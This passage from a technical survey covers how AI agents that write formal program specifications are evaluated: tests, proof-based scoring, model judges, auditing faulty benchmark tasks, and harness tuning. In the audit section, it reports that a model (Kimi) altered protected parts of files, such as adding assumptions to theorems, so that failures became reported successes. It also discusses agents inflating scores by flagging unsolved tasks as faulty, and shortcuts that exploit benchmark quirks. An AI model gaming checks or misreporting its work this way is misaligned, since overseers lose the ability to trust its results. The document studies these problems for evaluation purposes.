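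The drop for gpt5.3-codex means that, of its specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something wrong. In one task, the program had to divide a range of whole numbers into pairs with no common divisor greater than 1. The model's postcondition required only that the two numbers in a pair were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. The visible cases could not expose this kind of fault for any model, but gemini-3.1pro's score fell by only 4.6 percentage points.

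Gemini made the opposite mistake on another task. Its complicated postcondition about unions of intervals rejected correct answers. Opus passed the same task with a simpler condition on each column of a grid.

Many of these failures happened on problems the model could solve. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 tasks where each input had only one correct output and where gpt5.3-codex had written a faulty specification. When they asked the same model to solve each task with an ordinary Python program, it succeeded on 153.

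The model's specifications also varied between runs. In three runs over the whole benchmark, it passed 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6% of tasks. It passed 75.6% of tasks at least once but only 34.8% in all three runs.

### Compile errors and the limits of tests

Part of the score depends on familiarity with Verus. Of gpt5.3-codex's 245 failed specifications, 54 did not compile. Without those 54, its pass rate would be 64% (336 of 527). Compile and syntax errors were the most common outcome for the open-weight models in several test groups, even though the agents had documentation, a worked example and a long prompt written by Verus experts.

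The agents also had to stay within the part of the language that the evaluator can execute. A statement about all integers may be valid Verus, but the evaluator can't check it because a loop can't test every integer. On at least 86% of tasks, some model wrote an executable specification that passed every test, so the restriction did not make those tasks impossible. For the other tasks, we can't tell whether the models failed to understand the problem or the executable language was too limited. Researchers should report compile failures separately, because better documentation could reduce them without making the specifications that do compile more faithful.

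A specification can also pass every test and be wrong on some other input. To find out whether they had enough tests, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how often a smaller random sample of the tests would have caught the specifications that failed. They used the pass@k formula, with failed tests in place of successful attempts. For a specification that passes 48 of the 50 tests in a group, a sample of ten would include a failing test only 36% of the time. The models' measured pass rates fell sharply over the first few tests and levelled off at around 25 to 50 tests per group.

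More tests of the same kind would therefore probably add little. But the calculation uses only faults that the full collection exposed, so it can't estimate how many the collection missed. Unsound preconditions are the most likely to go undetected, because half the tasks have 12 or fewer invalid inputs.

### Scoring with proofs

If a trusted reference specification exists, the evaluator can ask for a proof that the agent's version is equivalent to it. The proof has two directions: soundness, where the agent's version implies the reference, and completeness, where the reference implies the agent's version. If the reference for `FindFirst` has all three postconditions and the agent's specification omits the no-earlier-match clause, completeness is provable but soundness is not, because the agent's version doesn't imply the missing clause.

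*Clever* (2025) tests agents on 161 Lean problems. For each problem, the agent writes a specification from a description and must prove it equivalent to a hidden specification written by a human. The agent must then write a program and prove that it satisfies the human's specification. VERINA also compares the agent's specifications with a reference, but uses tests when a proof attempt fails.

A completed equivalence proof shows that two specifications are equivalent, but a failed attempt may mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover is too weak. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this ambiguity can be. They wrote and reviewed Rocq specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems, then asked models to prove, case by case, that each specification accepted the known correct outputs. The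 best prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved every case for only 30.5% of the human-written specifications.

The same prover accepted 28.0% of the specifications that Gemini had written, which is low but close to the rate for expert-reviewed specifications. Yang and colleagues chose proofs about single cases because they are easier than full equivalence proofs, but the prover was still the main limit.

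The researchers also tested ten wrong outputs per problem, and these eliminated no further specifications from any of the six models. The surviving specifications may have been precise, but the test could also have missed weak ones. The researchers attempted a proof only if a language model first classified the specification as accepting the wrong output, so a classification error could let a weak specification pass.

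Stronger provers reduce the problem. Early models completed only one of the 161 *Clever* problems from start to finish. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which Anthropic's Claude Code solved nearly all of them with compiler feedback. That work also found errors in benchmark specifications. As proofs become easier, the accuracy of the reference specifications and the effort needed to write them matter more.

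Some methods need no reference. *VeriEquivBench*, by Zeng, Che and colleagues, uses a score based on whether Dafny can prove the agent's code and specification equivalent. This exposes a specification that is weaker than the code. It can't by itself expose a misunderstanding shared by both, such as when the code returns the last match and the specification requires it, but the task calls for a different one.

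Another option is to compare two independent formalisations of the same text, as in the clinical-trial study *When Verification Is Not Agreement*. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote both versions, they agreed on 59.3% of documents, contradicted each other on 26.4% and covered different rules on the rest. Some of this disagreement may come from the prompts, since the model was told to read the text literally for one version and to infer implied thresholds for the other. Disagreement is a good reason for a person to read the document, but two versions can also agree and both be wrong.

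### Language-model judges

A judge can compare a specification with the task description, so it needs neither tests nor a reference. Agarwal and colleagues checked gpt5.3-codex as a judge against their tests by asking it to assess the 527 of its own specifications that compiled. It accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that had failed a test (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed (8%).

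The judge's errors partly cancel in the total, so the share of specifications it approved, 68%, was only four percentage points above the pass rate from the tests. The errors matter more for a single specification, because about one in seven of those the judge approved was faulty. Some of the 26 it rejected may have had faults that the tests missed.

A judge that reads the description first may be biased towards finding a match and overlook a difference in the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this by splitting the work between two models. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the description, and the second compares that translation with the description. In one Dafny example, the task was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification kept everything except the last element. The first model described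 the specification as removing the last element, and the second flagged the contradiction.

To test the method, Amster and colleagues planted faults in some pairs of descriptions and specifications. They also rewrote some correct specifications without changing their meaning, so a judge could not do well just by detecting edits. The Dafny set has 362 pairs, and every faulty one still verifies. Each score below is the average of two percentages: the faithful pairs that the judge accepted and the faulty pairs that it rejected. In all three conditions, the judge could see the Dafny specification.

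| Judge | One call | One call with guidance on harmless rewrites and common faults | With the blind translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

The guidance alone produced most of the gain for every judge, and the translation did not help the strongest one. Giving Sonnet only the translation, without the Dafny text, raised its score further, to 93.1. An evaluator should therefore start with a strong judge and a list of harmless rewrites, and add the translation if it improves the scoring in a trial on labelled examples.

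Planted faults in short specifications may be easier to find than the ones agents make. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a judge on mathematical statements formalized in Lean, and the judge was right 84.5% of the time. On the graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 of 143 formalizations as unfaithful, but only 40 of those 78 were. Judge error rates from simple tasks may not carry over to difficult ones.

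### VeriBench's multiplied score

VeriBench combines a judge's estimate with checks by Lean. An agent receives a Python program and must produce a Lean version of it with tests, theorems about its behaviour and proofs. Miranda and colleagues describe a release with 884 tasks, but the main results come from 176 evaluation units drawn from 602 of them.

The agent's skill score has three factors. The first, *c*, is the share of files that compile. The second, *p*, measures how many theorems have complete proofs. The third, *t*, is a judge's estimate of how well the agent's theorems match those in a human-curated reference. The score is their geometric mean:

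score = (c × p × t)^(1/3)

Suppose one agent has factors of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The first agent's files compile and its proofs are nearly all complete, but its theorems cover little of what the program should do. Both agents have an ordinary average of 0.67, but the geometric mean is 0.45 for the first and 0.66 for the second. Because the geometric mean multiplies the factors, the first agent's poor coverage lowers its score sharply even though its other two factors are high.

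On Stanford's *VeriBench* page, Codex running GPT-5.4 had factors of 1.000, 0.237 and 0.102, so its score was the cube root of their product, 0.289. All its files compiled, but its theorems matched little of the reference. Gemini 3 Flash's theorems matched the reference best, at 0.156, but it scored only 0.111 because about four-fifths of its files failed to compile.

Each published score is the geometric mean of an agent's average factors, which can hide failures on individual tasks. Suppose an agent proves only irrelevant theorems on half the tasks, and states the right theorems but proves none of them on the other half. It produces no useful result on any task, but its average *p* and *t* are both 0.5, so it scores 0.63 if every file compiles. Evaluators should calculate the score for each task before averaging.

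VeriBench also has a five-factor score, which is the geometric mean of the original three factors and two measures of the reference's own quality. Codex gets 0.42 on this score, compared with 0.289 on the three-factor score, but the increase comes from the references, not the agent. The three-factor score is therefore the better measure of an agent.

The third factor is only as reliable as the judge. In a check with a different model, the correlation with the scores of five human raters was 0.61, and the rank correlation was about 0.38. Miranda and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.70 in a conference version with 896 tasks. These moderate correlations support the finding that agents' theorems miss much of the reference, but small differences in *t* between agents could be due to the judge.

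### When the agent can see faulty code

The agents in Verus-SpecGym write specifications from a description alone. An agent working in an existing project can also read the code, which may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which give wrong answers. The model receives the problem and a program but isn't told whether the program is correct.

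If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. Some of the models' specifications let wrong programs verify, either because they were too weak or because they described what the code did instead of what the problem required. For example, if the code for `FindFirst` wrongly started at `pos := 1`, a model might write a clause that rules out earlier matches only from position 1 onward. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem. An evaluation of specifications should include wrong programs and count a specification as a failure if it lets one of them verify.

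### SWE-Proof and real bug reports

The Nagini tasks mentioned earlier come from *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026). It uses bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and also has versions for Lean and for Velvet, a verifier for imperative programs in Lean.

For each report, a construction agent receives the developers' fix and the hidden tests. It writes a specification, a version of the corrected code that must pass verification, and a version of the faulty code that must fail it. Functions that the fix calls but doesn't change appear only as axioms, which state the properties the proof needs. The researchers test these axioms by running the real functions on random inputs and inputs that an agent chose.

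Each task then has to pass further checks. Small changes to the correct code should make verification fail, and the formal version of the code must agree with the real project on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Language-model auditors try to find a correct program that the specification rejects or a wrong one that it accepts. They also try to reconstruct the fix from the specification, which should not give it away.

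The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 repaired the software well enough to pass the hidden tests. The two rows with a verifier are averages over Nagini, Velvet and Lean.

| What the agent received | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The bug report | 85.0% |
| The bug report and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The bug report and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
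| The bug report, a verifier and SWE-Proof's specification | 95.1% |

Giving the agent a correct specification raised its success rate by about ten percentage points, but having it write its own did not help. Only about three of those points came from the specification showing which functions needed to change. Proof writing was not the obstacle, because even when the agent had to write the specification, it verified its code almost as often as it passed the tests. Ma, Mikek and colleagues conclude that the main remaining difficulty is writing a correct specification.

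Some of that difficulty is deciding what a vague bug report means. The construction agent could use the developers' fix and the hidden tests to resolve ambiguity, while the agent under evaluation had only the report and the project. The remaining seven points therefore combine the advantage of having someone else write the specification with the advantage of that author knowing which interpretation would pass the tests. An evaluator could separate the two by giving the agent a clarified English description that contains the same decisions as the specification.

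SWE-Proof also compares formal specifications with ones in structured English. With the English specifications, 97.8% of repairs passed the hidden tests, slightly more than with formal ones. But the rate fell to 80.0% when an auditor looked for inputs on which a repair behaved differently from the developers' fix. With formal specifications, also requiring the code to verify lowered the success rate by only 0.9 points. Because the two checks differ, the difference between the two drops doesn't exactly measure the benefit of formality, but it suggests that a clear English specification can be enough for a repair to pass the tests without fully determining the code's behaviour.

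The same kind of audit shows the limits of the hidden tests. Of the repairs that Opus made from the bug report alone, 85.0% passed the tests and 58.2% passed both the tests and the audit. Nearly a third of the repairs that passed the tests therefore differed from the developers' fix on some input, although a bug report may sometimes allow both behaviours.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues also examined the specifications directly. They gave Opus only the bug report and the project, asked for a specification, and had three language-model auditors vote on it. On average, 56% passed. The auditors rejected 42.5% for leaving part of the required behaviour unspecified, and 13.1% because a correct program would not have satisfied them. (The paper uses "faithful" for covering all the required behaviour, and its "sound" and "complete" are roughly the reverse of the definitions above.)

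When the agent wrote both a specification and a repair, 92.3% of the specifications failed the audit if the repair failed the hidden tests, compared with 50.5% if it passed. Difficult bugs probably explain some of this difference, since they make both jobs harder. A repair that passes the tests is not a reliable sign of a faithful specification, since about half of such repairs came with an inadequate one. Missing behaviour is the most common fault, so evaluators could list each requirement in the bug report and check that at least one clause of the specification covers it.

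## Checking the benchmark's own tasks for errors

Every score described so far depends on something the evaluator supplied, such as a specification, a reference or a set of hidden tests. If one of these is wrong, the benchmark can fail an agent for giving a correct answer.

### Why agents find faulty tasks

Suppose the bounds clause of `FindFirst` were `0 <= pos < a.Length`. An array that doesn't contain the key would then have no permitted answer, so no program could pass verification. A single-shot model would score 0 on this task whether it got the Dafny syntax wrong or wrote perfect code. An evaluator who saw only the zeros would probably conclude that the task is hard.

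An agent can correct its syntax, supply the invariants and narrow the failure to one clause. If it then tries an empty array, it can see that the clause is false whatever the code does. In Lean, it can prove that the required theorem is false.

In a preliminary experiment, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) gave several provers the reference specifications and implementations for 49 problems from *Clever*, the Lean benchmark described in the previous section, and asked only for proofs. The provers exposed 17 faulty entries in *Clever* and 6 in VERINA. Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, found errors because it also tries to prove the negation of its goal. Claude Code explained the errors in its replies and sometimes proved a corrected version without being asked.

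### The *Clever* audit

Sosso and colleagues then ran three agent systems on all 161 benchmark entries, with the same prompts and Lean tools: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and the open-source harness OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. For each entry, an agent wrote a specification from the description. A fresh copy of the agent then saw the reference specification and tried to prove the two equivalent. It could report success, failure, a faulty task, or a mismatch, meaning that both specifications were defensible readings of the description. It was prompted to give a rigorous argument for any fault or mismatch it reported.

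| Finding | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is arguably wrong | 80 | Entry 89 asks for a function that encrypts text, but the reference describes decryption |
| The fixed parts of the task make it infeasible | 4 | A proof for entry 123 would have to settle the Collatz conjecture |
| The description has another defensible reading | 13 | Entry 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list; the reference accepts any order, while Claude's specification keeps the original order |

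Entries 32 and 39 each appear in two rows, so the findings affect 95 distinct entries. The findings come from Claude's runs, which the researchers inspected. The researchers sent every finding to the benchmark's developers, who reviewed and accepted them all.

A wrong reference contradicts the description or its examples and needs correcting. An ambiguous entry has a sound reference but needs a clearer description or a grader that accepts every defensible reading. People can disagree about which problem an entry has. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) listed entry 30 as a defect because its postcondition was too loose. GPT-5.4 also attributed the problem to the reference, but the final audit classed the entry as ambiguous.

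Of the 80 wrong references, 48 were wrong because of how the author had written the Lean. The most common error, in 15 entries, was joining a condition to a requirement with "and" when the requirement should have applied only if the condition held. For example, the task in entry 49 is to compute a power of two modulo *p*. The reference includes *p* being positive as part of the required result, so no program can satisfy it when *p* is 0. In 12 entries, missing parentheses changed the meaning. The task in entry 45 is to compute the area of a triangle, but the reference constrains the area only when the side has length zero. Other references described the wrong behaviour, such as finding the smallest prime instead of the largest.

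Entry 32 requires a rational root of a polynomial of odd degree, but x³ + 2 has none. The reference accepts an approximate root instead. Neither the description nor the examples mention a tolerance, so every specification the agents wrote required an exact root. The benchmark's own implementation was also wrong because it used Newton's method, which can alternate forever between 0 and 1 on x³ − 2x + 2.

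### Why valid specifications were not accepted

With a minimal prompt, Claude wrote 147 valid specifications, but the benchmark accepted only 59. A specification counts as valid if the agent comparing it with the reference judged it a defensible reading of the description. The benchmark also requires the equivalence proof before it accepts a specification.

| Result for Claude's specification | Minimal prompt | With guidance |
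|---|---|---|
| Valid, and proved equivalent | 59 | 56 |
| Valid, but the reference is wrong | 66 | 70 |
| Valid, but the reference reads the description differently | 22 | 31 |
| Total valid | 147 | 157 |
| Faulty, or no result | 14 | 4 |

Claude could have matched a wrong reference only by reproducing an error it hadn't seen, and an ambiguous one only by guessing which reading the reference's author had chosen.

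The guidance combined advice that another copy of Claude had drawn from the first run with examples and test cases. It removed most of Claude's own errors, raising the valid total by ten. But better advice about writing specifications can't help an agent match a wrong reference, and more of Claude's specifications now differed from the references in defensible ways. Across all the runs, about half of these differences concerned which inputs to allow or how to treat unusual ones.

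Claude's fall from 59 to 56 accepted specifications could easily be chance, since six entries lost their equivalence proof and three gained one, with a single attempt at each. Accepted specifications rose from 49 to 56 for GPT-5.4 and from 34 to 42 for Kimi. It is more certain that Claude's ten extra valid specifications brought no increase in accepted ones. Asking Claude for several readings of each of the 105 entries without a proof from the guided run didn't help much either. Of the 290 candidates it wrote, only 15, covering 11 entries, matched the reference.

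An equivalence proof can also succeed when both specifications are wrong. *Clever*'s theorem has the form

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

where *f* is a program, *x* is an input, and *P* and *Q* are the two specifications. If no program can satisfy either specification on every input, both sides are false for every *f*, and the theorem holds whatever else *P* and *Q* require. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. A theorem that compares *P* and *Q* separately for each input would prevent this.

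### End-to-end results and their denominators

The success rate on the full task, which also requires a program and its proof, depends heavily on which entries are counted and which specification the program must meet.

| Criterion | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 evaluation: accepted specification, and program proved against the reference | 1 of 161 | 0.6% |
| Claude in the audit, same criterion | 59 of 161 | 36.6% |
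| Claude, same criterion, only feasible entries with a sound reference | 59 of 78 | 75.6% |
| Claude, program proved against its own valid specification, without the 4 infeasible entries | 151 of 157 | 96.2% |

Better models explain only part of the rise from 1 to 59. The original evaluation allowed 600 seconds, while the audit allowed up to an hour per attempt and gave the agents better tools. The 59 also includes entries that Claude solved only in an extra run, in which it wrote several candidate specifications. Without that run, Claude solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 56.

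Leaving out the faulty entries doubles Claude's success rate without adding any successes. The 96.2% rate also depends on a different criterion, under which Claude's program had to meet Claude's own specification in either of two runs, and a copy of Claude had to have judged that specification valid. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements, but the benchmark's developers reviewed only the findings about the benchmark. If the specification also had to match the reference, the same two runs would give 60 successes out of 157, or 38.2%. A report that an agent solves nearly all of *Clever* should therefore state which specification the programs had to meet and who judged it.

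### When agents help decide which tasks are unfair

If evaluators removed every task that an agent reported as faulty, the agent could raise its score by reporting tasks it could not solve.

In the *Clever* audit, the agents' complaints about the reference were fairly reliable. GPT-5.4 and Kimi had no part in the final verdicts, but at least one of them flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 entries that had a wrong reference or a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 also flagged it in eight entries with a sound reference, though five of those entries were ambiguous. The agents' reports of success needed checking too. In early runs, Kimi often changed parts of the file it was not allowed to edit, such as by adding an assumption to the theorem, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes.

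Ye and colleagues' benchmark of Lean repositories lets agents object to a task by submitting a formal proof. An agent can prove that the reference implementation violates the specifications, that no implementation can satisfy a particular specification, or that several specifications conflict even though each can be satisfied alone. During development, these proofs exposed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories. In one repository, a specification required a special result for the character `=`, while another rejected a range of characters that included it. Both had passed manual review. Of the two auditing agents, Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and Codex found the other five.

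*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) applied a similar idea to tasks with ordinary tests. One agent writes a Lean specification from the task description and the code, without seeing the tests. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks whether the specification contradicts a test. To evaluate the method, Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to conflict with the task descriptions.

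| Result with GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 57.0%, including 51.1% with a Lean proof | 60.2% |
| Conflicts missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No conclusion | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard's main advantage over the judge was that it usually gave no verdict when it couldn't find a conflict, while the judge called the task conflict-free. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard detected 72.8% of the conflicts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported nine of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, eight of them with proofs, and reached no conclusion on twelve.

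A SpecGuard proof shows that the two Lean translations conflict, but the original task may still be sound if either one is wrong. When the researchers reviewed 60 formalizations behind such proofs, they judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. Someone should therefore read the translations before removing a task.

Agreement among agents isn't conclusive evidence of a benchmark error either. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a case in which three models produced identical currency figures, which revealed that the reference used a scale factor the specification never defined. In another case, four candidates agreed on a figure, but the reference's different figure was correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly warns that five runs sharing one wrong convention can look just like a broken test suite.

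Agents are also less likely to get stuck on a fault that makes a task easier. Claude proved programs correct against the references for 34 of the 81 faulty *Clever* entries, including 13 of the 17 where the fault weakened the specification and 21 of the other 64. Evaluators therefore need some checks that don't depend on an agent getting stuck.

### Checking tasks before release

The first check is to compile the reference solution and prove it against the specification, using the same verifier version and time limit as the agents will have. A completed proof shows that at least one program can satisfy all the clauses together. This check would catch the impossible bounds clause in `FindFirst` and the conflict over the character `=`.

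The next step is to find at least one input that satisfies the precondition, since any program verifies if there are no valid inputs. If the reference proof fails, evaluators can test whether each clause can be satisfied on its own, which helps distinguish a clause that contradicts itself from two clauses that contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues proved in Lean that each clause can be satisfied on its own for representative hard tasks in AlgoVeri, such as maximum flow.

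The next step is to drop each clause in turn and look for unwanted programs that the weaker specification accepts. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sorting task, where a program could return any sorted list if the specification didn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. The results for `FindFirst` are as follows.

| Clause dropped | Result |
|---|---|
| Bounds | Dafny rejects the other clauses, because they could read outside the array |
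| Match | `pos := 0` passes for every array |
| No earlier match | `pos := a.Length` passes for every array |

If dropping a clause doesn't make the specification accept anything new, the clause may be redundant, or a mistake may have made it trivially true, as missing parentheses did in entry 45. This check can't reveal a requirement that the author forgot to write.

Feng and colleagues looked for missing requirements by generating inputs and outputs and checking for cases that the specification wrongly accepted. They also searched for a second acceptable output for the same input. These tests found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in Clever in less than a day on one laptop. The VERINA tests took nine minutes. An AI prover, which took about eight hours, helped raise the VERINA total to 16. Sosso and colleagues later classed 14 of the 18 flagged Clever entries as having wrong references and two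 as ambiguous.

Those tests caught only a fraction of the 80 wrong references, mostly ones with postconditions that were too loose. Evaluators can look for more by having agents write specifications from the description alone and try to prove them equivalent to the reference. A person then reviews each disagreement, along with the agent's proof or counterexample. In the *Clever* audit, comparing specifications exposed far more faults than trying to prove programs correct against the reference.

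Before judging an objection to a grader, reviewers should confirm that the task's reference solution passes that grader. *Veritas* ran 70 counterexamples that its auditing process had raised against ordinary graders. It confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Another failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks.

People can feasibly review a large benchmark if automated checks first select the tasks that may contain errors. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which also uses ordinary tests, two agent-based audits flagged 200 of 731 tasks, and 23 engineers decided whether each flag was correct. Reviewers shouldn't know which model raised an objection or how their decision would affect that model's score. They should also check some tasks that the agents didn't flag.

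An audit's results also depend on the reviewers' rules. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a person approved the classification of 2,821 programs that had earned a training reward but failed stricter tests. The share classified as genuinely wrong fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as the rules changed. An audit should therefore publish its rules and its results under earlier versions of them.

### Repairing, versioning and rescoring

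A repair can introduce a new error, so each repaired task should go through the same checks again. Seven of Ye and colleagues' bitmask specifications were false for some inputs. Their first repair for four of them still failed on extremely long bitmasks, and the second auditing agent caught the mistake. After the final repair, they proved all seven true of the reference implementation, which is stronger evidence than showing that the old counterexamples no longer work.

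Repairing a benchmark's tasks can raise or lower scores. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that scores changed by between +2.0 and −1.9 percentage points after repairs to a science benchmark, and recommends that a person approve each repair.

Repairing a benchmark can change agents' scores and rankings, so the repaired version needs a new version number and a list of the changed tasks with the reason for each change. The old version should remain available. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version of a workplace benchmark and 57% on the corrected one, although the repairs affected only about 14% of the tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares 19 agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, before and after repairs to 28 tasks. The overall order barely changed, but some closely ranked agents swapped places.

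An evaluator can rescore an old run if the repair changed only the hidden grader, by applying the new grader to the stored submissions. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) replayed 4,320 stored episodes with corrected labels, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop differed between agents, so the correction also changed the gaps between their success rates.

If the repair changed the specification or description that the agent saw, the evaluator has to rerun the task. Suppose the original `FindFirst` task lacked the no-earlier-match clause, and an agent submitted `pos := a.Length`. The stored program would fail the repaired task, but the agent might have written a proper search if it had seen the missing clause. Similarly, an agent may have spent its whole budget on an impossible specification when it might have solved the repaired one.

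Stored programs and proofs also let others check the scores, but publishing them could leak solutions into training data. Sosso and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of their solutions and share the full files on request, so recipients can confirm that the files are unchanged.

Suppose version 1.1 of the 200-task Dafny benchmark repairs the specifications of 12 tasks and removes 4. An agent had passed 137 tasks on version 1.0, including 5 of the repaired tasks and 1 of the removed ones. The evaluator reruns the 12 repaired tasks, at a cost of up to $60, and the agent passes 9. Its score rises from 68.5% to 71.4% (140 of 196), although the agent hasn't changed. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the evaluator can still report the agent's score on the 184 unchanged tasks, which is 131, and compare the agent with others on those tasks.

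## Measuring how far a system has been tuned to the environment

Developers can also raise an agent's score by running it on a set of tasks, studying the failures, and adjusting the prompt, the harness or the model. Some of these changes would help with any verified program, while others help only in the environment where the developers made them, and the score alone doesn't show which are which.

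### Four routes

Many developers start by reading failed episodes and revising the prompt. The optimiser GEPA automates this by having a model read the records and rewrite the prompt. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, applied it to hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round of tuning and 195 in the second, and the new text was organised as lessons about individual tasks. The first round raised the score on the tuned tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. After new tasks were added to the set, the prompt from that round scored 54.5%, slightly below the untuned agent's 56.8%.

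The last two percentages are consistent with 22 tasks run twice each, in which case they differ by a single trial. But the larger set included the tasks GEPA had tuned on, so the prompt probably did worse on the new tasks alone. The researchers work for RELAI, whose optimiser performed best in the comparison.

A program can also search for a better harness. In harness evolution, a model reads the records of past episodes, edits the prompts, tools or control code, and reruns the benchmark. After several rounds, the search keeps the version with the highest score. The model that attempts the tasks stays fixed, whereas training changes that model by rewarding it when the verifier accepts its work.

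The remaining way a system can become tuned to the environment is by relying on the format its tasks share. Tasks in a benchmark usually have the same file layout, tool names and report style, and a prompt, harness or trained model can come to depend on them.

| Route | Dafny example that may not carry over | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the prompt after failures | A note giving the invariant for one task | New tasks |
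| Searching for a harness automatically | Stored proofs that the harness inserts when it recognises a method name | New tasks, and a rerun without the stored proofs |
| Training the model in the environment | Skill with one harness's action format | A different harness and a different verifier |
| Relying on a shared format | Always calling the last lemma in the file, because the task authors put the useful one there | The same tasks with the lemmas reordered |

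### When adaptation is legitimate

An agent that learns Dafny's syntax has adapted to its environment in a legitimate way. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes legitimate adaptation from shortcuts by what a gain relies on. Adaptation is legitimate if it uses information that solving the task requires, such as the meaning of a tool or the content of a document. It is a shortcut if it uses a feature that the task doesn't require but that happens to point towards the answer in a particular release of the benchmark. In a benchmark of bug reports, for example, learning how a project runs its tests is legitimate, but reading the project's later history is a shortcut because the developers' fix may be visible there.

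For `FindFirst`, useful general advice is to turn a postcondition about the whole array into an invariant about the part already searched. This follows from how loop proofs work, so it should help on other tasks and with other solver-based verifiers. The rule about calling the last lemma in the file would stop working if someone reordered the file.

Some habits are harder to classify, such as writing actions in the form a harness can read. A model that learns to do this will waste fewer turns, which is a real improvement if its users will run it in that harness. But developers overclaim if they report the higher score as an improvement in proof writing. An evaluator therefore has to know what the developers claim, and which parts of the environment will stay the same in use, before deciding whether a gain is inflated.

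Measuring how much advice helps requires new tasks, even when the advice is good and general. In the *Clever* audit, for example, the guided prompt contained lessons from an earlier run on the same entries, so Claude's ten extra valid specifications don't measure how many it would gain on other tasks.

### Harness search on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested whether automated search finds better harnesses or mainly benefits from extra attempts. It used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The initial harness gave the model only a command line. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

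| Method | No tests available | Tests available, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 (one attempt only) |
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Successive revisions of the answer | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

When no tests were available, the model itself had to choose among its independent attempts, and the sequential methods returned their last attempt. Evolving one harness for all tasks gave a slightly lower average than leaving the harness unchanged, and lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. When tests were available, both kinds of harness search did much better than a single attempt, but revising the answer with a fixed harness did better still. Most of the apparent improvement came from having several attempts, since a single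 attempt with the evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, only 2.1 percentage points more than with the initial harness.

This comparison may be unfair to harness search, because a good harness can be reused on thousands of later tasks, which may justify an expensive search. To measure that benefit, the researchers divided the benchmark into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. They evolved a harness on the search tasks, chose the best version on the validation tasks, and ran it on the test tasks. The average score was 63.2% with both the initial harness and the evolved one. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

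The researchers interpret this result as severe overfitting, meaning that the search had tuned the harness to the peculiarities of its own tasks. The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence that the harness didn't improve much. A single attempt had gained only about two points even when the search and evaluation tasks were the same, so there was little gain to lose on new tasks. With only 34 test tasks and two runs per model, the experiment could also have missed an improvement of a few points.

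Banning edits that refer to particular tasks may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining edits are useful. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESS COMPASS*, reject any edit that names a particular task or test, and any code that runs only when words from particular tasks appear. In five rounds, their search raised GPT-5.4's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66%, and they report that the harness also helped on held-out tasks and with other models. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same restriction to questions about US Treasury documents, the resulting harness scored 64.0% on held-out questions, compared with 68.0% for the initial harness.

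### Harness search in long games

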